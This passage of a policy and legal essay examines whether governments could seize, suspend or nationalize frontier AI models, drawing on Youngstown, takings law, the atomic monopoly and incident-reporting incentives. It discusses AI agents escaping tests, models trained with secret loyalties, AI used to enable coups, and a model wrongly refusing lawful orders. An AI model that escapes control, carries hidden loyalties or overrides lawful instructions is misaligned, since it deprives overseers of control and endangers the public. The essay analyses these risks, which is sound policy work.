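Jackson wrote that if a president seized property under a statute, courts would support the seizure with "the strongest of presumptions." The Selective Service Act of 1948 comes close to authorizing the seizure of an AI system. It lets the president take over the plant of a producer that refuses or fails to fill an order for goods the armed forces need. A president could order a model for the military and try to seize the company's data center if it refused, though nobody has tested whether a model counts as goods or a data center as a plant. The act would be much less useful to a president who wanted to keep everyone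 from using the model.

*Youngstown* limits the president less than Black's opinion suggests when Congress has been silent. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman only because Congress had prescribed other procedures, and thought that a president otherwise has extensive power in a grave emergency. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. Justice Harold Burton expressly left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion or attack. So four of the nine justices accepted some independent emergency power, and a fifth did not rule it out. If no statute addressed the subject, a president who seized servers to stop agents from spreading would have a respectable argument. The argument would be much weaker for seizing a company because its next training run might be dangerous, since there would be time to ask Congress.

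It is not always clear whether Congress has been silent. In 1947 it rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in labor disputes, and the Court later counted this against Truman. If Congress voted down a bill to let the president seize AI models, a later seizure would probably fall into Jackson's weakest category. A bill that dies without a vote is much weaker evidence of what Congress wants, so supporters of a seizure power have a reason to avoid a vote they expect to lose.

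A 2023 New Republic article calling for presidential action on AI argued that *Youngstown* was different because the steel industry was making steel, not a potential threat to the existence of the state. The gravity of the emergency mattered to Clark, but this distinction does not answer Black, who held that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress "in both good and bad times." Truman's lawyers had also said that he was averting a national catastrophe. The article's better argument is that its own plan, which would put government observers on company boards, is not a seizure because it leaves the companies privately owned.

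### Who pays when the state stops a danger

Congress can authorize a seizure, but the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause may then require just compensation. In *Youngstown*, Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that seizing a plant, even for a week, is a taking, and that only Congress can authorize a taking because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it.

The government has not always had to compensate owners when it destroyed their property to stop a danger. Pacific Legal Foundation (2024), a property-rights group, cites three Supreme Court cases in which owners received nothing: a building that officials destroyed to stop a fire, railroad bridges that the army destroyed in the Civil War, and an oil terminal that the army destroyed in the Second World War before the enemy could capture it. The group regards these cases as a narrow exception for necessity.

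In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied the exception to ordinary policing. An armed fugitive had barricaded himself in Carlos Pena's print shop. After a thirteen-hour standoff, police fired dozens of tear gas canisters into the building and then found that the fugitive had already escaped. Pena put the damage at more than $60,000. He agreed that the police had acted reasonably but objected to bearing the cost. The court held that the Takings Clause does not cover destruction that is reasonable and necessary for public safety.

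Pena lost even though the police were wrong about who was in the shop, because nobody disputed that they had acted reasonably at the time. A company whose model officials delete in a false alarm could lose for the same reason.

Other courts disagree about how far the exception goes. By the Ninth Circuit's count, four federal appeals courts have rejected a blanket exemption for actions under the police power, the state's general authority to protect public safety. The Seventh Circuit has adopted one, as have two other courts in unpublished decisions. *Baker v. City of McKinney* concerned a Texas house that police wrecked while pursuing a kidnapper. In that case, Justice Sotomayor (2024), joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, called the scope of the exception an important question that has divided the courts. According to the Institute for Justice (2024), the two justices observed that the city would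 undoubtedly have owed the owner compensation if it had razed the house to build a park. Pena asked the justices to hear his case in April 2026, and his petition was still pending in August.

Whether the government owed an AI developer compensation would depend largely on what officials did with the model. If they deleted runaway copies during an attack, they would probably owe the developer nothing, even in courts that reject the blanket exemption. The Fifth Circuit, one of those courts, denies compensation when destruction was objectively necessary "in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to persons." A training run that might produce a dangerous model in a year is not an active emergency. If the government halted one by regulation, a court would probably ask how much value the owner had lost and how reasonable the owner's expectations had been, and companies often lose such cases.

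If officials instead took the weights and kept them, a large claim against the federal government would go to a specialist court whose decisions the Federal Circuit reviews. The Federal Circuit rejects the blanket exemption, but in a case about computer parts with counterfeit marks it accepted that goods properly seized under the police power are not taken for "public use." Customs had held the parts for over four years, and the importers received no compensation. Weights that the government merely stored would resemble those parts, but if an intelligence agency ran the model, that would be public use and the developer would have a strong claim.

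This gives the government a useful incentive to lock up a dangerous model rather than use it, because locking it up would cost much less. But the incentive depends on courts knowing when the government is using a seized model, and a classified program may not reveal that.

People disagree about whether the state should pay even when the Constitution does not require it. Pena's argument that one person should not bear the cost of protecting everyone is appealing when the owner is innocent, and the Ninth Circuit noted that states and cities may choose to pay. A developer that built the dangerous model is not in Pena's position, and full compensation would reward recklessness. But a developer that expects to lose everything has a reason to hide problems. A sensible statute might require the state to pay bystanders whose servers officials had to shut down, and to pay a developer only if it promptly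 reported the danger.

The Takings Clause could also apply to some of the milder powers. Musser (2026) warns in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that forcing developers to disclose trade secrets to the public could violate the Constitution. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to stop a California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data. Confidential reports to a regulator avoid most of this problem, but the public can't see them.

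### Half the stock, or a golden share

Takings law is the biggest obstacle to plans for state ownership of AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50 percent of the stock of major AI producers through what he called a one-time tax, arguing that they had built AI from humanity's collective knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) replied that calling it a tax makes no difference, because the plan would transfer control as well as money. If a court agreed that this was a taking, the government would owe about $500 billion in compensation for half of a company worth $1 trillion.

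Governments can get stakes more cheaply by bargaining for them. In early June, senior Trump administration officials were discussing "partnerships" in which the government might acquire shares in AI companies or share their profits. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) also reported that officials were considering a stake. The administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. President Trump approved the purchase of U.S. Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel on the condition that the government receive a "golden share," which lets it veto decisions such as closing a plant. A Harvard Law Review essay, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, argues that the arrangement is legally sound and supports it.

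A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto the release of a dangerous model without taking custody of it, but officials could also use the share to veto a release for any other reason. The administration has used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, which may be good industrial policy but has nothing to do with a national security emergency.

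### The atomic monopoly

The United States has tried a state monopoly on a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs) and of nearly all the plants that could make it. The act also barred patents on atomic weapons and offered compensation for those it revoked.

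The monopoly kept the bomb out of private hands and put civilians in charge of a program that the army had run, but it did not stop other countries from building their own. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies who had worked inside the wartime project. Britain, which the act cut off from American data, tested one in 1952.

Congress had an easier task in 1946 than it would have with AI. The government already owned the important plants because it had built them during the war, so there was little to expropriate. Taking over OpenAI and Anthropic would mean buying two of the most valuable private companies in the world. Fissionable material is also scarce, hard to make and, unlike model weights, impossible to copy.

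Of the act's provisions, a government might most want to copy the secrecy rule. The rule restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the commission declassified the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment somebody thinks of it, even a private person working independently. An equivalent rule for AI could cover a graduate student's idea for training a model with a tenth of the compute.

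The rule's main test in court came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government sued to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

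Warren did not consider how much an injunction would help, and it turned out to help very little. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article that November. No appeals court ever decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from the article, but that is mostly because the materials are so hard to get.

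A published AI training method could be more dangerous than a published bomb design, because anyone with enough chips can use it. It would also be harder to suppress, since thousands of researchers in many countries work on the same problems. A born-secret rule for AI would probably slow the spread of some methods but also make criminals of people who had only worked out a method themselves.

The state kept its monopoly on atomic weapons, but its monopoly on atomic power lasted only eight years. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under license, largely because it wanted a civilian power industry, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. Civilian and military uses of AI are harder to separate, because the model that helps a hospital write software may be the same one that helps a spy agency break into computers.

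### Arguments for public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that if investors decide the two companies cannot make money, the government should turn them into public agencies instead of letting them collapse. Under their proposal, national laboratories would develop the models, and something like a public utility would run the data centers. Congress would oversee the work, the public could see more of it, and developers would no longer train rival models at ever larger scale to impress investors.

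Of nationalization's benefits, ending the race between companies is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. A single owner could decide to wait, without the embedded evaluators that Amodei wanted so that companies could trust one another's restraint. But this works only inside one country, and nationalization could replace the race between companies with one between states. The Cairo Review warns that China will see American laboratories with close ties to the state as part of a national security project, and that both governments may then pull their laboratories closer.

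Other supporters distrust the present owners. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs cannot be left in charge of it. Another argument is that taxpayers who share the risk of a new technology should, in fairness, have a chance to share the profit. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* weighs this argument against the traditional American fear of cronyism. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits.

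A milder version leaves the companies in private hands. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) proposes that the government build its own data centers and models alongside private ones and regulate the private industry like a utility. Sitaraman and Pascal stress hiring, because an agency with its own experts can judge what contractors tell it. Such experts would also help in an emergency. Officials who had trained large models themselves would have been better able to judge Amazon's report about Fable in June 2026. Public AI would do little, however, to stop a private company from training a dangerous model.

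Schneier and Sanders are less convincing about staff. They would bring the highest salaries into line with the civil service and let unhappy employees go elsewhere. That is fair to taxpayers, but a government that nationalized a laboratory because its work was dangerous would not want the people who know how to repeat that work looking for jobs abroad.

### Arguments against it

In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer rejected both government ownership and softer "partnerships." He argued that officials would choose which companies succeed, that companies would compete for favors instead of customers, and that new firms would find it harder to enter the market. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run the Board, found it so devoted to protecting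 existing airlines that he helped abolish it.

The argument about innovation will not persuade anyone who wants frontier AI to advance more slowly, but the argument about politics should. An agency that protects existing airlines costs passengers money, but one that protects an existing AI project might overlook evidence that the project is unsafe.

Thierer's concern about speech is stronger still. Many people use AI to learn about public affairs, and a government that owned the main models could influence the models' answers about the government. R Street cites the Federal Communications Commission chairman's threats to broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war as evidence that officials use whatever leverage they have. The Volokh Conspiracy asks progressives whether they want someone like Trump to control the AI industry, and advises them not to create powers they would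 fear an opponent using.

State ownership could also weaken outside criticism of AI developers' safety practices. METR could publish its criticism of Anthropic's risk report because the company gave it access and did not veto the review. A state laboratory could classify the same findings. The Atomic Energy Commission had less reason for secrecy when a 1947 memorandum instructed staff to classify documents about human experiments if the documents might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The commission was also responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

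Private companies also hide information, as Anthropic's redactions show, but a government can demand it from them. If the government owns the laboratory, only the courts, the legislature and leakers can bring hidden information to light, and secrecy law makes all three less effective.

### Guarding companies without owning them

Some of the case for state ownership is really a case for better security. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The companies would stay private, but their owners would no longer decide how much protection is enough. IAPS's *After Mythos* (2026) also proposes that the government help protect model weights from theft and sabotage, and says that most frontier companies'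 current security leaves them vulnerable.

The administration has started to do this with companies that agree. In June, a week before the export-control letter to Anthropic, President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which told defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with "willing" AI companies on securing the most advanced models. Just Security reports that the memorandum lists help with vetting personnel as one form these partnerships could take. Foreign engineers have reason to worry about vetting, since officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models.

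Protecting models from theft is a good alternative to seizure if the danger is theft. It also makes seizure more effective, because seizing a model contains it only if nobody has already stolen a copy. It does not help with a developer who has lost control of its own model or who decides to keep going after a warning. It may also bring soft nationalization closer. A company whose staff need government clearances and whose data centers rely on government guards will find it hard to refuse the government's next request.

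### Rule with fewer people

The most serious objection to seizing AI is that a government with the most capable systems might need far fewer people who could refuse its orders. This objection applies more to AI than to steel or uranium. Such refusals can matter a great deal, as they did in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so.

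*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could take power if AI systems can do the work of such people. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey them personally. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into systems that other people trust. Or a group could have exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design or strategy, and so outmatch everyone who might resist.

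Seizure could make each of these easier. It could give the executive branch a capable AI workforce that it did not have to recruit. It could also put training under a single chain of command, with fewer outsiders who might notice a hidden loyalty in the model. If the government took all the leading models, it would also have the exclusive access that the paper warns about. A president who seized steel mills, as Truman did, needed steel executives to keep the furnaces running, but a president who seized a sufficiently capable model might not need its developers after the first few weeks.

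This is not yet possible, because soldiers still carry the guns and AI agents still make mistakes that people have to catch. The office work of repression, such as reading messages and compiling lists of suspects, is much closer to being automated than the physical work. Automating the office work alone would matter, because a secret police force that needs few informers and clerks has few people who can leak or resign.

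One reply is that private owners pose the same danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* counts company executives among the possible plotters. The New Republic warned in 2023 that a company's AI might one day have an independent capacity to wage war, and argued that the Constitution may require the government to step in. Chief executives are unelected, and a company that supplies models to the army could build a hidden loyalty into them before delivery. If one company were far ahead of its rivals, a government that left it alone would be choosing to accept these risks.

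State control of the most capable AI is more dangerous than private control, because a government already has an army, police and prisons, which a company would have to overcome to take over a country. Seizure puts that force and the AI under the same control, and it removes some of the people best able to expose misuse. This is a reason to seize AI only when a private holder is close to overpowering the state or losing control of its model, and to keep several independent holders the rest of the time. However, having more companies with dangerous models increases the chances of theft, misuse and accidents.

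The objection is also much weaker when officials only lock up a model than when they use it. If nobody runs the model, no one gains a workforce, so the danger begins when the executive starts to use it.

A legislature could therefore make its consent a condition of use. Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown* suggests why this condition would fit the American Constitution. The president commands the army, he wrote, but "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command." The Constitution also limits army appropriations to two years, so Congress must regularly decide whether to keep an army. If AI systems come to do the work of soldiers and officials, the same principle would require a statute before the executive could deploy a seized model for anything beyond testing, and a new vote every two years to continue using it.

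A legal requirement for Congress's consent would not restrain a president whose AI systems obeyed illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents in government be designed to refuse illegal orders, much as the South Korean commander did. Congress could make that a condition of its consent and have its own experts test for it. The experts might miss a hidden loyalty, and a model might wrongly classify a lawful order as illegal and refuse it, which is what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. Congress might also consent too easily because, as Jackson noted, party loyalty extends a president's control into the other branches. He added that only Congress itself can prevent the loss of its power.

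## The argument that coercion costs legitimacy and trust

A president who wants AI systems that obey illegal orders is dangerous because of bad intentions. Critics of coercion also have an argument that applies to honest officials who shut down a model for good reasons. It has four premises:

1. AI safety depends on information and cooperation that companies, researchers and other states can withhold.
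2. People cooperate more with an authority they think is fair.
3. Coercion without fair procedure makes an authority seem less fair.
4. Powers that a government takes in a crisis tend to outlast it.

According to this argument, a government that coerces people unfairly gains control now but has less of it later, because people tell it less about the next danger. Waiting for the crisis to pass isn't enough to restore trust, because the government still has the power that frightened people. The argument concerns only coercion without fair procedure, so someone can accept it and still want officials to be able to take a model offline.

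### Reporting an incident or hiding it

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, only OpenAI could work out whose agents were responsible. Governments often depend on developers for this kind of information, so it matters whether developers want to share it.

Suppose a company finds that its agents have escaped from a test and nobody outside has noticed. If it reports the escape, officials suspend its model with probability s, at a cost to the company of S. If it says nothing, somebody discovers the truth with probability d, and officials then suspend the model for certain and add a fine, F. Reporting is cheaper if

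s · S < d · (S + F)

Suppose a suspension would cost a company $500 million, and officials suspend 40 percent of the models whose makers report an escape. Reporting then costs $200 million on average. California's law on frontier AI caps fines at $1 million per violation, so if a hidden escape has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, and discovery brings both a suspension and the maximum fine, silence costs only about $50 million on average. A company that cared only about money would not report. To make reporting less expensive than silence, officials could raise the fine to more than $1.5 billion, get much better at discovering hidden escapes, or suspend fewer of the models whose makers report them.

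Some employees will report an AI system's escape regardless of the formula. California's law protects certain safety staff from retaliation by their employer, but it can't protect them from the government's response. An engineer who expects the government to respond to a report by taking the company's main product away from millions of users has a reason to hope that the problem was minor.

Aviation provides the best evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were wary of reporting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has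 no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports.

Denmark's experience is closer to an experiment. In 2001 its parliament let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without penalty. The air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. There was no comparison group, and many of the new reports probably concerned trivial events, but a rise that large is hard to explain unless controllers had been leaving mistakes unreported.

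A government that gains the power to shut down AI systems may stop fewer incidents if companies respond by reporting less. Suppose that without the power, officials hear about 80 percent of serious incidents and persuade the developer to stop in half of those, so they stop 40 percent overall. With the power, they stop 90 percent of the incidents they hear about. If companies keep reporting as before, officials now stop 72 percent. If officials hear about only 40 percent, they stop 36 percent, and the power has made everyone slightly less safe. The two systems stop equal numbers when officials with the power hear about roughly 44 percent of incidents, so reporting would have to fall by almost half to cancel the benefit. The Danish figures suggest that fear can reduce reports by far more than that, although serious incidents are harder to hide than minor ones.

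The aviation model does not fit AI perfectly. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so readers could identify the company behind a report about 1,200 runaway agents even if its name were removed. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, whereas a developer's shareholders may be far from the harm. Aviation regulators also use coercion, as they did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, but pilots report because the FAA treats an honest report differently from a cover-up.

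The June 2026 order to Anthropic began with Amazon's report of a bypass. Researchers who find another will know that reporting it can take a model offline worldwide. Some will hesitate to report it, while a competitor might be more eager to.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their own incidents since then. This is weak evidence against the premise, because nobody can count the incidents that companies hid, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the July break-in. Threats can even increase visible cooperation. Ryan (2026) recounts in *When the Guardrails Come Off* that OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology. But a company can sign an agreement and still withhold its most serious concerns from the government.

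### How allies reacted in June 2026

Other governments can withhold cooperation too, and the June order gave them a reason to do so. A European Commission spokesperson said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. The Edge Singapore reported that Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed that the US government saw Europe "as an enemy". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed that countries are vulnerable when they rely too heavily on certain models.

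Some governments and their advisers wanted to attract Anthropic or its staff. The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic* (2026) described a letter from the Austrian government asking the EU to explore hosting the company. The French AI and Digital Council's note on the shutdown, *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), urged France to take seriously the chance to recruit foreign developers affected by American restrictions. The council also identified the main weakness of a plan like Austria's, which is that the US government could still switch off an American service even if the data and chips were on French soil.

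The order harmed safety most clearly by cutting off access to Mythos, and this harm didn't depend on any change in attitudes. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access. Its testers were looking for the kind of weakness that had worried the White House, so for more than two weeks the order left fewer people able to find one.

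It is harder to tell whether allies will cooperate less in the long run. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, as saying that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. Iwry's prediction is the four-premise argument applied to foreign policy.

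So far the allies' behavior has changed less than their language. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, in late June, the same month as the order. On July 30 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centers, but it offered less public money than it had talked about in early 2025. Japan's new project to develop its own models for robots plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still be exposed to American export controls. The Commission released the EU's main package of laws on technological independence nine days before the order, so the package was a response to older worries.

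AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) says the response was muted partly because losing Fable for a short time did little economic harm, since other models could do most of what Europeans wanted from it. Another reason is that building a rival to Anthropic takes years and enormous sums of money. Six months of inaction is therefore weak evidence of what allies will do over a decade.

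Customers can switch models faster than governments can build alternatives, and many have been moving to open-weight models. The June order probably didn't start this shift, because Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a popular platform for accessing AI models, already came from Chinese companies. In August, another Fortune (2026) article reported that 6.1 percent of businesses that paid for AI were paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January. It attributed their appeal mostly to lower prices and greater control.

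Customers who want that control can run downloaded weights on private servers, where no suspension order can cut them off. If enough customers switch for this reason, the American government will be able to suspend only models that fewer people use. Developers could also protect their models from suspension by publishing the weights, but Anthropic and OpenAI have a strong reason not to, since they make money by selling access to models that nobody else has.

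### Whether fair treatment makes people cooperate

The psychologist Tom Tyler contributed most to the idea that people cooperate with authorities they consider fair. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), his team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. The team asked residents how often they broke six everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, how likely they thought they were to be caught, and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and the courts.

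People who thought the authorities were legitimate reported obeying the law more, and legitimacy mattered more than the perceived risk of getting caught. Their view of legitimacy depended heavily on whether the police and courts had treated them fairly, even if the outcome went against them. Tyler defined fair treatment as a chance to speak, neutral decisions, respect, and officials whose motives seemed trustworthy. Legitimacy of this kind is called procedural because it comes from how an authority decides rather than how well its decisions turn out.

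Tyler's survey and most later research are correlational, so they can't easily separate cause from effect. Someone who already respects the police may see a brusque officer as fair and also drive within the speed limit. Rick Trinkner and colleagues tested this in 2019 by measuring young people's views of the police and later showing them an invented encounter. Those who had respected the police more at the start rated the same officer as fairer. Causation therefore runs at least partly from respect to perceived fairness, the opposite of what Tyler's theory requires.

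Glenn Walters and Colin Bolger pooled 64 studies in 2019 and found that perceived fairness was quite strongly associated with legitimacy, but that both were much more weakly associated with obeying the law. In a 2017 review, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that researchers had not yet shown that fair treatment causes people to obey the law.

Experiments give mixed support:

| Experiment | What the researchers did | Result |
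|---|---|---|
| Brisbane, published 2013 | Randomly chose 30 of 60 roadside breath-test operations, where police explained the test, invited questions and thanked drivers | Drivers rated these police as fairer and said they were more willing to comply |
| Scotland, published 2015 | Repeated the idea with Scottish road police | Drivers were less satisfied than those who got an ordinary stop |
| Three American cities, published 2022 | Gave randomly chosen officers 40 hours of training in fair treatment and sent them to crime hot spots | Crime was 14 percent lower than in the comparison areas, but residents' views of police legitimacy were not measurably different |

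Only about 13 percent of the roughly 21,000 Brisbane drivers returned their questionnaires, and they reported attitudes rather than behavior. The American trial measured crime itself, so its result is stronger evidence. But if fair treatment reduced crime there, it does not seem to have done so by making residents think better of the police, which is how it should work according to Tyler's theory.

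In a 2013 review of police programs, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues found that programs aimed at fair treatment raised the odds of compliance or cooperation by a factor of about 1.6. If half of people would have cooperated anyway, about 62 percent would do so after fair treatment. That would be a useful gain for a regulator, but more than a third of people would still not cooperate.

AI companies are also very different from drivers at a roadblock, because they have lawyers, shareholders and a great deal to lose. Research on regulated businesses is a closer match. A 1994 study of Australian nursing homes by John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that compliance improved more by the next inspection where managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But inspectors may have trusted the managers who were already likely to improve. Fairness probably matters more to engineers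 deciding whether to mention a worry than to a board deciding whether to defy an order.

Evidence on unfair treatment suggests that trust is easier to lose than to gain. In 2006, Wesley Skogan compared surveys from several cities and found that a bad encounter with the police lowered people's confidence 4 to 14 times as much as a good one raised it. Some people may have called an encounter bad because they already distrusted the police. But if the ratio is roughly right, one order that people consider unfair could undo the trust a government built through years of cooperation.

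The June order fell well short of Tyler's standards, because Anthropic had little chance to speak and its court fight with the Pentagon gave it reason to doubt officials' motives. As his theory predicts, the company objected to the procedure, not the power itself. Yet it promised officials more cooperation when the order ended. Fear can produce cooperation as effectively as respect can, at least where officials can observe it. Weber doubted that self-interest could sustain a system of rule, and that doubt applies here because a company that cooperates out of fear may stop when it thinks nobody is watching.

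### Powers that stay after the crisis

Ryan, who has worked in fragile and post-conflict countries for three decades, states the fourth premise as "Emergency powers outlast emergencies." Researchers have tested the related claim that emergencies damage democracy.

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. When Lührmann and Rooney (2020) revised the paper as *Autocratization by Decree*, the estimate rose to 75 percent for the same number of democracies over the same period. A change that large suggests that the exact figure depends heavily on the method of analysis. Both estimates are relative increases, so if a democracy ordinarily had a 2 percent chance of beginning to erode in a given year, its chance during an emergency would be between 3.2 and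 3.5 percent.

The two researchers explain in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) that they took account of other influences such as economic development and inequality. But they chose the word "fever" in their first title because a fever can be a symptom of illness. Leaders may declare emergencies in order to weaken democracy, and countries in deep trouble may have both emergencies and failing institutions. Turkey's government jailed more than 40,000 people under the emergency it declared after the failed coup of 2016, but critics had been accusing it of authoritarianism for years before that.

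The type of crisis also seems to matter. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions*, which covers established democracies from 1973 to 2018, found that democratic decline was linked to emergencies over domestic, man-made events but not to those that followed natural disasters. This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that emergency powers do not automatically corrupt whoever holds them. But an AI incident would be man-made, and officials would have companies and users to blame.

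Governments also break their own emergency rules fairly often. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were instead substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely in countries with better rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. The rule of law result might arise because countries with strong courts and detailed rules have more rules that a government can break and more judges who can identify violations. That would not explain the result for permissive provisions, which suggests that giving a government more latitude does not keep it within the law.

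There is evidence on the other side too. Some human rights treaties let states suspend certain obligations in an emergency, which is called a derogation, if they give formal notice. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that most states did not use derogations to increase violations. Among states whose democracies were already declining, those that had given notice were less likely to adopt abusive and discriminatory policies, although derogations did not always protect against abuse. This may be because governments that announce what they are doing attract more scrutiny.

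None of these studies measures how long emergency powers last, so the American record is more useful on that question. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list that runs to June 2026, shows that the oldest emergency still in force dates from November 14, 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the total at 48.

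Congress had tried to prevent this. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 banking emergency, according to Little. Three years later the National Emergencies Act ended them and provided that new emergencies would lapse after a year unless the president renewed them. The Iran emergency has now lasted longer than the banking emergency had by 1973.

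The yearly deadline failed because renewal is easy and Congress lost its veto. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, explains that Congress had meant to end emergencies by legislative veto, a vote that needed no presidential signature. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now effectively needs a two-thirds majority to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

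The number 48 is less alarming than it sounds, because many of the old emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, terrorists or drug traffickers, and few Americans notice them. A better example for AI is the emergency that President George W. Bush declared in August 2001, when Congress let the main export-control statute lapse. The emergency kept the Export Administration Regulations in force until Congress passed a new statute in 2018, and the Commerce Department later used those regulations against Anthropic. Nobody abused the emergency in any dramatic way, but the temporary legal fix became permanent, and the Brennan Center still listed it as in force in 2026.

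Newer emergencies are more worrying. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on the first day of his second term and renewed it in January 2026. Diamond points out that the administration used it to keep coal plants open while trying to block wind farms, which makes little sense if the country is short of energy. The declaration also made it possible to waive limits in the Defense Production Act, the law that the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic a month after the renewal.

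Posner and Vermeule reply that emergency powers can shrink as well as grow, and American history has plenty of examples. Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918 two years after the First World War ended. The government closed its camps for Japanese Americans by 1946, and in 1988 Congress apologized and paid each survivor $20,000. Americans had far more freedom of speech in 2000 than in 1900, despite two world wars and the Cold War.

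This is a good reply to the claim that every emergency leaves a country less free, but it is less comforting to people who lose their liberty before the restrictions end. Some wartime laws are also still in force. Prosecutors charged Edward Snowden in 2013 under the Espionage Act, which Congress passed in 1917. The repeals also suggest that restrictions are easier to end when they visibly hurt many people. An agency's authority over a few AI companies might attract little public attention and last much longer.

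The June order fits both sides' accounts. The government lifted it after 18 days, unusually quickly for a restriction. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. That power matters more than the lifted order to a company deciding what to tell officials.

### Doing nothing can cost legitimacy too

A government can lose far more trust by failing to prevent a disaster than by acting to prevent one. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan abolished its nuclear safety regulator, which critics had accused of being too close to the industry. The regulator's good relations with the companies did not protect its legitimacy. If officials declined to shut down an AI system to avoid using coercion, and it then killed thousands of people, the public would be unlikely to approve of their restraint.

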